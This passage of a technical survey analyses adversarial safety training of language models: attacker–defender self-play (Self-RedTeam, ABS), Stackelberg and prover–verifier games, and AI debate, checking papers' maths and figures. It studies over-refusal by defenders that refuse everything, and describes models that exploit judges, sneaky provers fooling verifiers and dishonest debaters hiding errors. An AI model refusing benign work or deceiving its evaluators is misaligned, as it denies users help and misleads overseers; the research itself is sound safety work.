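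Taken literally, the equation is wrong, because if $J_A = -J_D$ and both depend on the same $\theta$, the two gradients sum to zero. The right-hand side follows only if each role gets credit for its own text alone, with the other role's text treated as given. Self-RedTeam trains this way, so the right-hand side describes its core update, but that update is not the gradient of the summed objectives.

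The paper's next step has a similar problem. It estimates how a small defender step of size $\eta$ affects the attacker:

$$J_A(\theta + \eta \nabla J_D) \approx J_A(\theta) + \eta \, \langle \nabla J_A, \nabla J_D \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions agree and negative when they conflict. La Malfa and colleagues write that when the directions align, improving the defender also helps the attacker. But when the objectives are exactly opposed, the inner product is $-\lVert \nabla J_D \rVert^2$, which is never positive. A better defender lowers the attacker's payoff in any zero-sum game, whether or not the two roles share weights, so this calculation doesn't isolate the effect of sharing them.

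A small change does isolate it. Let $g_D$ and $g_A$ be the directions that improve each role when it gets credit only for its own text. A shared update moves the weights by $\eta(g_D + g_A)$. To first order, each role then improves against the opponent's old version by

$$\text{defender: } \eta\big(\lVert g_D \rVert^2 + \langle g_A, g_D \rangle\big), \qquad \text{attacker: } \eta\big(\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + \langle g_A, g_D \rangle\big)$$

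With separate weights, the inner product disappears from both expressions. If both directions have length 1 and their inner product is −0.5, sharing weights halves the progress of each role. At −1 the update is zero, so training stops at a point that is not an equilibrium, since each role could still improve. If the inner product is positive, sharing speeds up both roles.

This interference is hard to see during training because the two inner products cancel when the updated roles play each other. The average score changes by $\eta(\lVert g_D \rVert^2 - \lVert g_A \rVert^2)$, just as it would with separate weights. To detect the interference, a developer would have to test each role against an opponent from outside the run.

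### Resisted and successful attacks

La Malfa and colleagues also reason from the sign of the reward. When the defender resists an attack and $r$ is positive, the update reinforces the safe reply and discourages the prompt, so the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles. When an attack succeeds and $r$ is negative, the update reinforces the prompt but suppresses the weakness that allowed it to succeed. They conclude that the model settles into a "stagnant middle ground" where both roles are compromised.

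A separate attacker would receive the same signals, since any attacker should drop failed prompts and repeat successful ones. The harm must come from overlap in the weights, and the signs of the rewards do not determine that overlap. Under the paper's reward assumptions, refusing a malicious prompt also scores 0, so a plain refusal would contribute nothing to either term.

In practice, Self-RedTeam subtracts the role's average from each score and divides the result by the role's standard deviation. Suppose the defender scores 2 in 90% of rounds and −2 in the rest, every round has an attacker, and there are no extra rewards.

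| Outcome | Share of rounds | Defender's score | Defender's adjusted score | Attacker's adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack resisted | 90% | +2 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Attack succeeds | 10% | −2 | −3 | +3 |

A rare success now counts nine times as much as a failure. If the trainer pooled both roles before adjusting, every outcome would count as 1 or −1. Liu and colleagues found that adjusting each role's rewards separately was critical for a single model to learn from opposite rewards. Subtracting a constant makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, which is another reason the sign of one reward doesn't show the direction of training.

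The role instructions also matter, because they let one network behave as two policies. La Malfa and colleagues, however, omit them from their notation "without loss of generality" and write the attacker and the defender as one policy. If the model stored its probabilities in a table, attacking and defending would use different entries, and $\langle g_A, g_D \rangle$ would be zero. In a neural network, this inner product depends on how much the two tasks rely on the same weights.

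The formula for the role-credited update is therefore sound, and interference is possible. Self-consistency, the stagnant middle ground and the loss of exploration are interpretations. La Malfa and colleagues' later work on mosaic attacks reports a numerical analysis in which the gradients conflicted when a single model learned both roles. This analysis makes interference more plausible but does not measure how much robustness the defender loses.

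### Attackers that refuse to attack

Sharing weights can also fail more visibly, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 to 5,000 attacks per model from the second half of training and had another language model count the refusals.

| Model trained with Self-RedTeam | Attacker refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.27% |
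| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 7.21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.11% |

An attacker that declines to rewrite a harmful seed loses, because it sends the defender a harmless message on which the defender easily scores full marks. The defender's results look good, but it gets no useful practice.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the original Llama's safety training carries over into the attacker role, and they take the lower rate for the abliterated copy as a sign that training partly corrects this. But the abliterated copy rarely refused anything before training, so at least some of its refusals as an attacker may have come from what it learned as a defender. Learning to refuse as a defender doesn't always have this effect, since the Qwen defenders also learned to refuse more harmful prompts, yet their attackers almost never refused.

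An attacker with its own weights can still refuse requests if it starts from the same cautious model. *MAGIC* reports that the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B refuses many rewriting requests even as a separate attacker, and it prepares its attacker with an extra training step first. Paulus and colleagues start theirs from an abliterated Llama. Separate weights allow these changes to the attacker without removing the defender's safeguards.

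Paulus and colleagues also argue that a finished model is necessarily unsafe as a defender if it can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted. Liu and colleagues recognise the risk and recommend restricting downloads, adding instructions that block the attack templates, and monitoring the model with safety classifiers. A developer with two models can keep the attacker private instead.

The later work on mosaic attacks deals with the misleading training signal by giving its judge a separate label, "defanged", for exchanges in which the attacker never posed a real threat. The defender therefore doesn't get the credit it would for refusing a genuine attack.

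### A frozen model with two adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS) as a cheaper alternative to two full models. It freezes the base model and gives each role a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies the frozen ones. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

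Each role's updates change only its own adapter, but the attacker still influences the defender through the prompts it sends. The later paper proves that, for a fixed attacker and a sufficiently smooth objective, a small enough gradient step improves the defender unless the defender's gradient is zero. It adds that this result does not imply safety, robustness or convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

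The "100x greater parameter efficiency" that La Malfa and colleagues claim refers to the number of trained weights, not to training time. For Qwen2.5 7B at rank 16, the adapters add 80 million weights, or 1.1% of the model, and 100 training steps take about two and a half hours on three H200 processors. The largest run, on the 14B model at rank 32, added 250 million weights and took five hours. Self-RedTeam took 2 hours 14 minutes for the 7B model on four H200s, without supervised training.

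### Results on three Qwen models

ABS uses the same reward, judge and instructions as Self-RedTeam. The table gives percentages for the original model, Self-RedTeam and ABS, in that order. The last row averages five tests of reasoning and mathematics.

| Test | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 24.1 / 15.6 / 8.8 | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6 | 11.9 / 5.6 / 9.3 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1 | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6 | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6 |
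| Attack success, Do Anything Now | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0 | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3 | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6 |
| Benign compliance, XSTest | 96.0 / 93.2 / 95.2 | 91.2 / 88.8 / 88.4 | 98.4 / 96.8 / 96.8 |
| Reasoning and mathematics | 74.5 / 67.1 / 73.8 | 85.0 / 81.8 / 84.7 | 87.4 / 87.8 / 87.4 |

ABS was clearly safer than Self-RedTeam at 3B and preserved more of the model's reasoning ability. At 7B the safety results were mixed, and at 14B Self-RedTeam did better on two of the three attack tests shown. If interference between roles is Self-RedTeam's main weakness, it seems to matter less in larger models, which may have more capacity to keep the roles separate.

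The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role separation, because ABS also trains far fewer weights and uses different learning rates for the two roles. Training one adapter for both roles would be a better control, but La Malfa and colleagues compare ABS only with full fine-tuning.

Some runs collapsed, including the 7B model at rank 32, which was still working after 50 steps. By step 100, its XSTest compliance had fallen from 90.4% to 3.2% and attack success on WildJailbreak had reached 100%. Collapsed Qwen models typically produced strings of exclamation marks, so the 100% probably reflects how the benchmark scores nonsense. Liu and colleagues had argued that adapter-based safety methods are brittle, whereas Self-RedTeam transferred from Llama to Qwen without changes to its main settings.

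### Playing against the other method

La Malfa and colleagues also tested each method's attacker against the original model and the other method's defender. Each test used 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attacker | Against original, 3B | Against original, 7B | Against the other method's defender, 3B | Against the other method's defender, 7B |
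|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 18% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | 35% | 24% | 17% | 18% |

The tests against the original model are the best evidence that separation strengthens the attacker, because both attackers face the same opponent. But part of the gap at 3B arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to produce a usable prompt.

The other columns provide less evidence about the defenders. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the Self-RedTeam defender is "markedly more permissive", but it faced the stronger attacker. At 7B, replacing the original model with the Self-RedTeam defender cut the ABS attacker's success by a quarter, and replacing it with the ABS defender cut the Self-RedTeam attacker's success by a third. With 100 requests per test, the difference between these reductions could easily be chance.

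### Conflicting figures

The baseline results also differ from those of Liu and colleagues, even for models that had not been retrained. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5 7B before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Measured by | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Benign compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4 → 48.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7 → 72.6 | 91.2 → 88.8 |
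| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 → 41.1 | 82.4 → 82.8 |

For this model, all three teams found that Self-RedTeam reduced attack success, but only La Malfa and colleagues found that it increased over-refusal on XSTest. They also found an increase for the 3B and 14B Qwen models, whereas Liu and colleagues found a slight decrease at all three sizes. Paulus and colleagues used a different judge, which could explain their lower figures. The other two teams used the same evaluation toolkit, so their disagreement is harder to explain, and it weakens the claim that colliding gradients make Self-RedTeam over-refuse.

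La Malfa and colleagues also give two XSTest compliance rates for their 7B ABS model, 0.884 in the main results and 0.915 in a breakdown by type of harm. Only 0.915 supports their statement that ABS improved on the original model's 0.912, and that figure is probably a copying error. XSTest has 250 benign prompts, so a compliance rate must be a multiple of 0.004, and 0.915 is not. The same model also scored exactly 0.915 on the test's 200 harmful prompts. If 0.884 is correct, ABS complied with seven fewer benign prompts than the original model and one fewer than Self-RedTeam.

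### The same equilibria

Separate adapters put more pressure on the defender, but they do not shrink the set of equilibria. That set depends on the rewards and the available strategies, and ABS keeps the rewards of Self-RedTeam. Under the safety theorem's reward, the always-refuse defender and the oracle are both still equilibrium strategies. Under the reward used in training, the refusal term rules out always refusing whether or not the roles share weights, provided the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Separate adapters remove only the extra points where training can stop because the two roles' updates cancel.

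A stronger attacker may still affect where training ends, but the result is not necessarily better. In the later multi-turn experiments, which also used separate adapters, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 15.4% to 7.3% for a Qwen3.6 model and from 42.1% to 36.2% for a Gemma 4 model. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for the Qwen model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for the Gemma model, even though the training data included benign prompts and the judge could flag unnecessary refusals.

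## Does it matter which player commits first?

A developer can also choose which player fixes its strategy first. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, taking into account that the follower will observe it and play a best response. In a finite zero-sum game, the order does not change the value, and a defender that goes first still loses nothing by refusing everything. In some other kinds of safety training, going first can remove a useless equilibrium.

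### Why the value stays the same

Suppose the kicker in the penalty game has to announce its strategy to the keeper. Announcing a shot to the left would be a mistake, but announcing that a coin toss will decide the side does no harm, because the keeper doesn't know how the coin will land. If the keeper saw the result of the toss, the kicker would never score. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that in theory a follower may observe the leader's mixed strategy, but in practice it more often sees only the action taken.

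When the follower sees only the mixed strategy, the order never changes the value. Let $(A^*, D^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium with value $v$, and let $V$ again be the defender's average reward. Then

$$v = \min_A V(A, D^*) \le \max_D \min_A V(A,D) \le \min_A \max_D V(A,D) \le \max_D V(A^*, D) = v$$

The two equalities hold because $A^*$ and $D^*$ are best responses to each other. The defender gets the max-min by committing first and the min-max by responding. It can't do worse by responding, because it then knows the other player's strategy. Since the chain begins and ends with $v$, both orders give $v$.

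A defender that commits first must guarantee $v$, as it must at a Nash equilibrium, so its optimal strategies are the same. In the two-prompt game, the always-refuse defender and the discriminating defender both guarantee 0, so committing first doesn't favour either.

The order can still affect safety. Suppose there are two harmful prompts and the attacker commits to sending only one. A defender that refuses that prompt but would give a harmful answer to the other is playing a best response, and the attacker can no longer switch. The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues therefore doesn't extend to a defender that only responds to a committed attacker. *MAGIC* avoids this problem, even though its attacker moves first in each round, because its defender must have a best reply to every possible prompt.

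A developer who releases a model has in effect committed first, because the model's policy stays the same until the next update and attackers can probe it for weeks. Committing first does not hurt the defender at an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but real training often does not meet those conditions.

### When the order matters

The order can matter if a neural network can't represent the mixed strategy it needs. Suppose a small defender can learn to resist either role-play attacks or attacks written in another language, but not both, and its weights can't represent an even mixture of the two defenses. Each successful attack lowers its score by 1. If the defender commits first, the attacker uses the other kind of attack and the defender scores −1. If the attacker commits first, its best strategy is to use each attack with equal probability, and the defender scores −0.5. A developer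 could also get −0.5 when committing first by training both defenders and picking one with equal probability for each conversation, but releasing only one network gives −1.

Training in turns can hide this loss. If the attacker is frozen while it uses role-play, the defender learns to resist role-play and scores 0. If training ends there, the developer sees a perfect score, but the first attack in another language succeeds. The defender trained last, against a fixed attacker, but after release the defender is fixed and the attacker responds to it.

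In a game that is not zero-sum, committing first can be an advantage. Suppose monitoring a conversation costs a developer 1 and an undetected attack costs it 10. Attacking costs the attacker 1 and brings in 3 if nobody is monitoring. If both choose at the same time, at equilibrium the developer monitors two thirds of conversations, the attacker attacks in a tenth of them, and the developer loses an average of 1 per conversation. If the developer can publicly commit to monitoring slightly more than two thirds, the attacker would lose on average by attacking, so it stops, and the developer loses only about 0.67 per conversation. Without the commitment, this would not last, because the developer would stop monitoring once the attacks stopped.

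Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study deterrence of this kind in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In their model, the defender first decides how much to invest in finding weaknesses before attackers do and in repairing them afterwards. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Majumdar and Chavan work out the smallest investment that deters attacks, and when it is best to fund both activities, one or neither.

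They also prove that testing and repair eventually resolve every attack in any finite set of $N$. If each unresolved attack has at least an $\epsilon$ chance of being found each round, the probability that any remain after $t$ rounds is at most $N(1-\epsilon)^t$. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each per round, about 990 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remain. The proof assumes that repairs last, which is doubtful for defenders that forget how to handle earlier attacks. The theorem also covers only attacks, so a defence that blocked every input would satisfy it immediately.

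### A Stackelberg defence against jailbreaks

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a jailbreak as a conversation in which the defender leads. In each round, the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it and writes the next prompt. *MAGIC* instead counts a prompt and its reply as one round. Prompts and replies alternate in both models, so which player "leads" depends partly on where each round starts.

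A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, while a safe conversation and a blocked one are both worth 0. The reward measures only safety, so blocking everything is an optimal commitment for the defender.

Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, simulates an attacker that explores variations of earlier prompts. It stores every prompt that has caused a jailbreak in the real conversation or in simulation. It then blocks any new prompt whose embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) is within a distance of 0.35 of a stored prompt's embedding. The table gives the average number of jailbreaks in 100 rounds against the stronger of two attack methods.

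| Model | Without the defence | With the Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence helped every model, though it helped Llama only modestly. With 200 rounds, jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 79.0 to 39.4, but many attacks still succeeded.

Simulated threats led to only about ten blocks per run, which Han and Zhu cite as evidence that the defence is precise. The attack search generated all the queries, so the count doesn't show how often the defence would block ordinary users. The embeddings all have length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart. With a blocking distance of 2, the defence would block everything after storing its first dangerous prompt, and its results in the table would still look excellent.

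The experiments don't establish a Stackelberg equilibrium either. Han and Zhu consider a conversation stable when the attacker's average success with nearby prompts is small. But an attacker would look for the best nearby prompt, and an average of 1% could mean that one prompt in a hundred works.

### Provers and verifiers

Going first makes a clearer difference in a prover–verifier game. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a weak but trusted verifier to answer yes-or-no questions with help from a stronger, untrusted prover. The verifier earns reward for correct answers, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when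 the answer is no.

In the useless equilibrium, the verifier ignores the prover. Suppose half the answers are yes, the prover sends random messages, and the verifier guesses, so it is right half the time. If only the verifier changes and starts checking proofs, it finds no valid ones, always answers no, and is still right half the time. If only the prover changes and starts sending valid proofs, the verifier ignores them. Neither gains by changing alone, although both would gain if they changed together.

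A verifier that commits first can avoid this. If it commits to accepting only valid proofs, the prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever one exists, and the verifier is always right. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play, which differ in who chooses first and when the players learn the question.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Both choose at once, then see the question | Good protocols are equilibria, but so is ignoring the prover |
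| Verifier chooses before the prover and before the question is known | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Prover chooses, then the verifier, then they see the question | The prover avoids revealing anything useful |
| Verifier already knows the question when it chooses | The verifier can simply fix the right answer, so no checking develops |

The third row fails because a verifier that responds to a known prover can use any pattern in the prover's messages. The prover therefore does best to send messages with no pattern, which Anil and colleagues call "flooding the zone".

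Their experiments used ordinary alternating updates instead of the order that the theory recommends, because working out how a follower would respond to each change by the leader takes a lot of computation. Alternating updates correspond more closely to simultaneous play, but their small systems still reached useful equilibria. In one task, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign in an image but could examine only part of the image, and the prover learned to send the plus sign's location. They then froze the verifier and optimised messages to deceive it. At least 99% of its yes answers were still correct, compared with none for a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover.

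*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to school mathematics. One language model played both a helpful prover, rewarded for convincing and correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for convincing but wrong ones. The paper proved that a verifier-led equilibrium exists exactly when the verifier is complete and sound, provided that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. In training, each new verifier learned from solutions by earlier provers, and the provers then trained against it. The verifier therefore responded to past provers instead of anticipating the next one as a Stackelberg leader would.

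The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to fool each new verifier. Human checkers with 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work over successive rounds. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. A reward that closely followed the theorem trained less well than one that departed from it.

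Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that a model trained in a prover–verifier game was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To avoid this loss, they train a solver for correctness outside the game, freeze it, and then train a second model to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. On their test, the rewritten solutions were 56.9% correct, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for an ordinary prover–verifier game. They didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check, and they note that their ordinary prover wasn't given space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

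### Honest play in debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving et al. hope that, if this is true, both models will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium.

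One of their examples is counting the primes up to a large number. A debater that gives a false total for the primes up to a million must also give a false count for one of the two halves. Its opponent points to that half, the debater gives counts for the two quarters within it, and so on. After about 20 steps only one number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Nobody has to check the whole list, because the opponent knows where the error is.

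In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found with human debaters that the opponent often doesn't know where the error in a dishonest argument is. Suppose the question is whether a very large number has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test shows that it does, but nobody can find them. A dishonest debater can claim that there are no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and dividing the range further doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The judge sees one side defending a long argument and the other insisting that it contains an error somewhere, which is also what the judge sees when a dishonest debater attacks a long, correct argument.

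Limits on the players' strategies matter here too. An honest debater with unlimited computing power would find the factors and win, but with limited computing power, lying may do as well as honesty, and the judge's verdict is then weak evidence of the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the side arguing for the correct answer earns more even with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument.

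### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A human judges the final claim. The prover's reward for correctly identifying an error in the estimates is proportional to the size of the error.

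The estimator therefore doesn't have to find a hidden flaw. If one of ten claims is false and neither player knows which, the estimator assigns each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, and the estimate for that claim will be off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

The solution concept changes too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where it commits first. The estimator has to follow because the proof constructs the estimator's strategy by playing repeatedly against a fixed prover. The bound on the estimator's size grows exponentially with $q$, the number of smaller claims in each round. It includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

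The result also requires stable arguments, in which small errors in the smaller claims rarely overturn the conclusion. The chance of overturning it must be at most $\rho$ times the largest chance of error in any one claim. If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds support it, $\rho$ is 4. If only 50 of 99 support it, a single error is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that a 2026 revision fixed.)

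Only the protocol's usefulness depends on stability. When a prover has no stable argument, the estimator can still win, so the protocol rejects some true claims along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the work in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied that the work should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Barnes had always thought the hard part was accepting good arguments, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

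In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove the dependence on which player commits first. Their first debater states which of the smaller claims are true. Its opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, which wins the debate, or picks a claim to examine. If the first debater falsely says that two thirds of studies support a conclusion when at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies it cites must be misrepresented, so checking one at random exposes a lie at least one time in four. With $d$ levels of argument, the chance of exposing a lie is at least $\rho^{-d}$, and the players repeat the debate enough times that a lie would almost certainly be exposed.

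Honesty is now a dominant strategy: it is each player's best choice whatever the other does, so neither has to anticipate or observe the other's choice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but their results are theoretical. Their protocol handles the same class of stable problems as the earlier protocol and still rejects the argument that rests on 50 studies out of 99.

### Debate in training

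In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. When they trained the solver alone, it learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained high through much more training. Accuracy reached 77.3% when they trained on the correct answers.

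The useless outcome appeared in early runs without a word limit. The critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A solver that loses whatever it writes has little incentive to be correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful criticism. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

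*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also treats exploitation of the judge as unsolved, and tests panels of several judges as a remedy. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough among the things debate still needs. A defender stuck on refusals also lacks those exploration guarantees.

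### Refusals and uninformative arguments

The useless outcome in attacker–defender training is a refusal, whereas in debate it is an argument that gives the judge no information. A defender that always refuses is more like a verifier that rejects every proof, which is sound but not complete. Anil and colleagues penalise such a verifier for each true claim it rejects. A safety-only reward has no such penalty, so it rewards only soundness.

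Having the verifier commit first works because both players gain from a valid proof when the answer is yes. The verifier can therefore commit to checking and expect the prover to cooperate in those cases. In a zero-sum game, an attacker never has a reason to cooperate, so the defender gains nothing by committing first. Benign users would respond well to a helpful defender, but they are not players in the game.

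Prover–estimator debate is also zero-sum, but its rewards separate good play from bad. With $d$ levels of argument, an honest prover with a stable argument can guarantee itself at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Against a good enough estimator, a prover that is right only half the time can get at most half of that, plus a small error term. An unreliable prover therefore can't secure the value of the game, whereas a defender that always refuses can do so under a safety-only reward. The difference may be hard to learn from in practice because it is so small. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the honest prover's guarantee is about 0.004, while the last round alone can add or subtract up to 1 from its reward.

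## How can one tell which equilibrium was reached?

Average reward can't identify the equilibrium, because every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value. In the two-prompt game with a bonus for benign answers, the always-refuse defender and the discriminating defender both score 0 against the equilibrium attacker. To find out which one training has produced, a developer has to send prompts that this attacker never sends. Some runs don't reach any equilibrium, even though their reward looks high and steady.

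### Exploitability

Exploitability is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses. Against the attacker $A$, a defender $D$ could raise its score from $V(A,D)$ to the best that any defender gets. The attacker could lower the score from $V(A,D)$ to the worst that any attacker can inflict on $D$. Adding the two gains cancels $V(A,D)$ and leaves

$$E(A,D) = \max_{D'} V(A,D') - \min_{A'} V(A',D)$$

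The sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and computing it doesn't require the value of the game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls this sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for the average per player. The sum is also commonly called the duality gap.

In the two-prompt game, let $a$ again be the probability that the attacker sends the benign prompt, and $p$ and $b$ the probabilities that the defender answers the harmful and the benign one. The best defender against this attacker scores $0.5a$. The worst attacker for this defender always sends the harmful prompt, which gives a score of $-p$. So

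$$E = 0.5\,a + p$$

If the attacker sends the benign prompt 10% of the time and the defender answers the harmful one 5% of the time, exploitability is 0.1. The probability $b$ doesn't appear in the formula, so exploitability is the same whether the defender answers every benign prompt or none. When $a$ and $p$ are zero, exploitability is zero for both the always-refuse defender and the discriminating defender.

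A developer can get around this by measuring exploitability under a different reward from the one used in training. Under the earlier penalty for benign refusals, refusing the benign prompt costs the defender 0.5 and answering it scores 0. The best defender then scores 0 against any attacker, while the worst attacker uses whichever prompt the defender handles worse:

$$E = \max\big(p,\; 0.5\,(1-b)\big)$$

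The always-refuse defender now has an exploitability of 0.5, and the discriminating defender still has 0. In practice, this means training one attacker to find benign prompts that the defender refuses and another to find harmful replies.

The duality gap works better in generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator tries to spot a generator's fake data. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* because the two networks' loss curves oscillate and don't show whether the generator is improving. They proved that, if the networks can represent any function, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and the generated data, so a gap of zero means that the generator matches the data distribution exactly. When they trained a generator on handwritten digits and it came to produce only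 one digit, the gap levelled off above zero. The discriminator in such a case can gain by noticing the missing digits, but an attacker under a safety-only reward gains nothing when answers are missing.

### What each outcome looks like

The table shows the measurements one would expect after several kinds of run, assuming a safety-only reward. "Earlier attackers" are copies of the attacker saved during training.

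| Signal | Always refuses | Discriminates | Attacker refuses or repeats itself | Gibberish | Cycling | Judge exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's reward | Maximal | Maximal | Near maximal | Depends on judge | Rises and falls | Near maximal |
| Attack success in training | None | None | Near zero | Depends on judge | Rises and falls | Near zero |
| Refusal of held-out benign prompts | Nearly total | Rare | Varies | Rare, but answers are useless | Varies | Varies |
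| Attack diversity | Any | Any | Low | Any | Shifts over time | Any |
| Distance from reference model on benign prompts | Large | Small | Varies | Very large | Fluctuates | Varies |
| Reward variance | Zero | Zero | Near zero | Depends on judge | High over time | Near zero |
| Success of a newly trained attacker | None | None | High | Depends on judge | High | High under another judge |
| Success of earlier attackers | None | None | Low | Depends on judge | High for some | Low under training judge |
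| Verdict of another judge | Same | Same | Same | May differ | Same | More harm |

The first two columns differ only in how the defender treats benign prompts. In both, the attacks can have any level of diversity, because an attacker that never succeeds earns the same reward for every prompt.

If the reference model was helpful, the defender's distance from it distinguishes the first two columns without a judge. Suppose the reference model answers 90% of benign prompts. A defender that refuses them all has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model of at least $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3, on those prompts. A defender that answers them all can have a divergence as low as $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.1. The developer has to measure the divergence on benign prompts alone, because an average over mostly harmful prompts would hide the difference.

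Two tests are enough to confirm that training produced a discriminating defender. The defender should give useful answers to held-out benign prompts, and it should withstand a newly trained attacker when a judge not used in training scores the replies. If it fails the benign test, reading a few replies shows whether it refuses or writes nonsense. If it fails against the new attacker, the developer can score the same replies with the training judge. If that judge rates them harmless, the training judge was at fault. Otherwise, replaying earlier attacks helps to distinguish cycling, where some of them work again, from an attacker that didn't explore enough during training. A real run may have several of these problems at once.

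### Self-RedTeam's training curves

The training curves of Liu and colleagues show that a high training score can be misleading. A defender trained alone on fixed prompts quickly became almost perfectly harmless on them, and it correctly refused or complied more often than the self-play defender did in its own training. The self-play defender started poorly and improved as its attacker succeeded less often. On new prompts, the self-play defender did better, as these percentages for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model show.

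| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench attacks | Compliance, XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Defender alone on fixed prompts | 51.4 | 8.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.7 | 37.7 |

The score on fixed prompts measures how well the defender has learned those prompts, but the score in self-play can rise either because the defender has improved or because the attacker has got worse.

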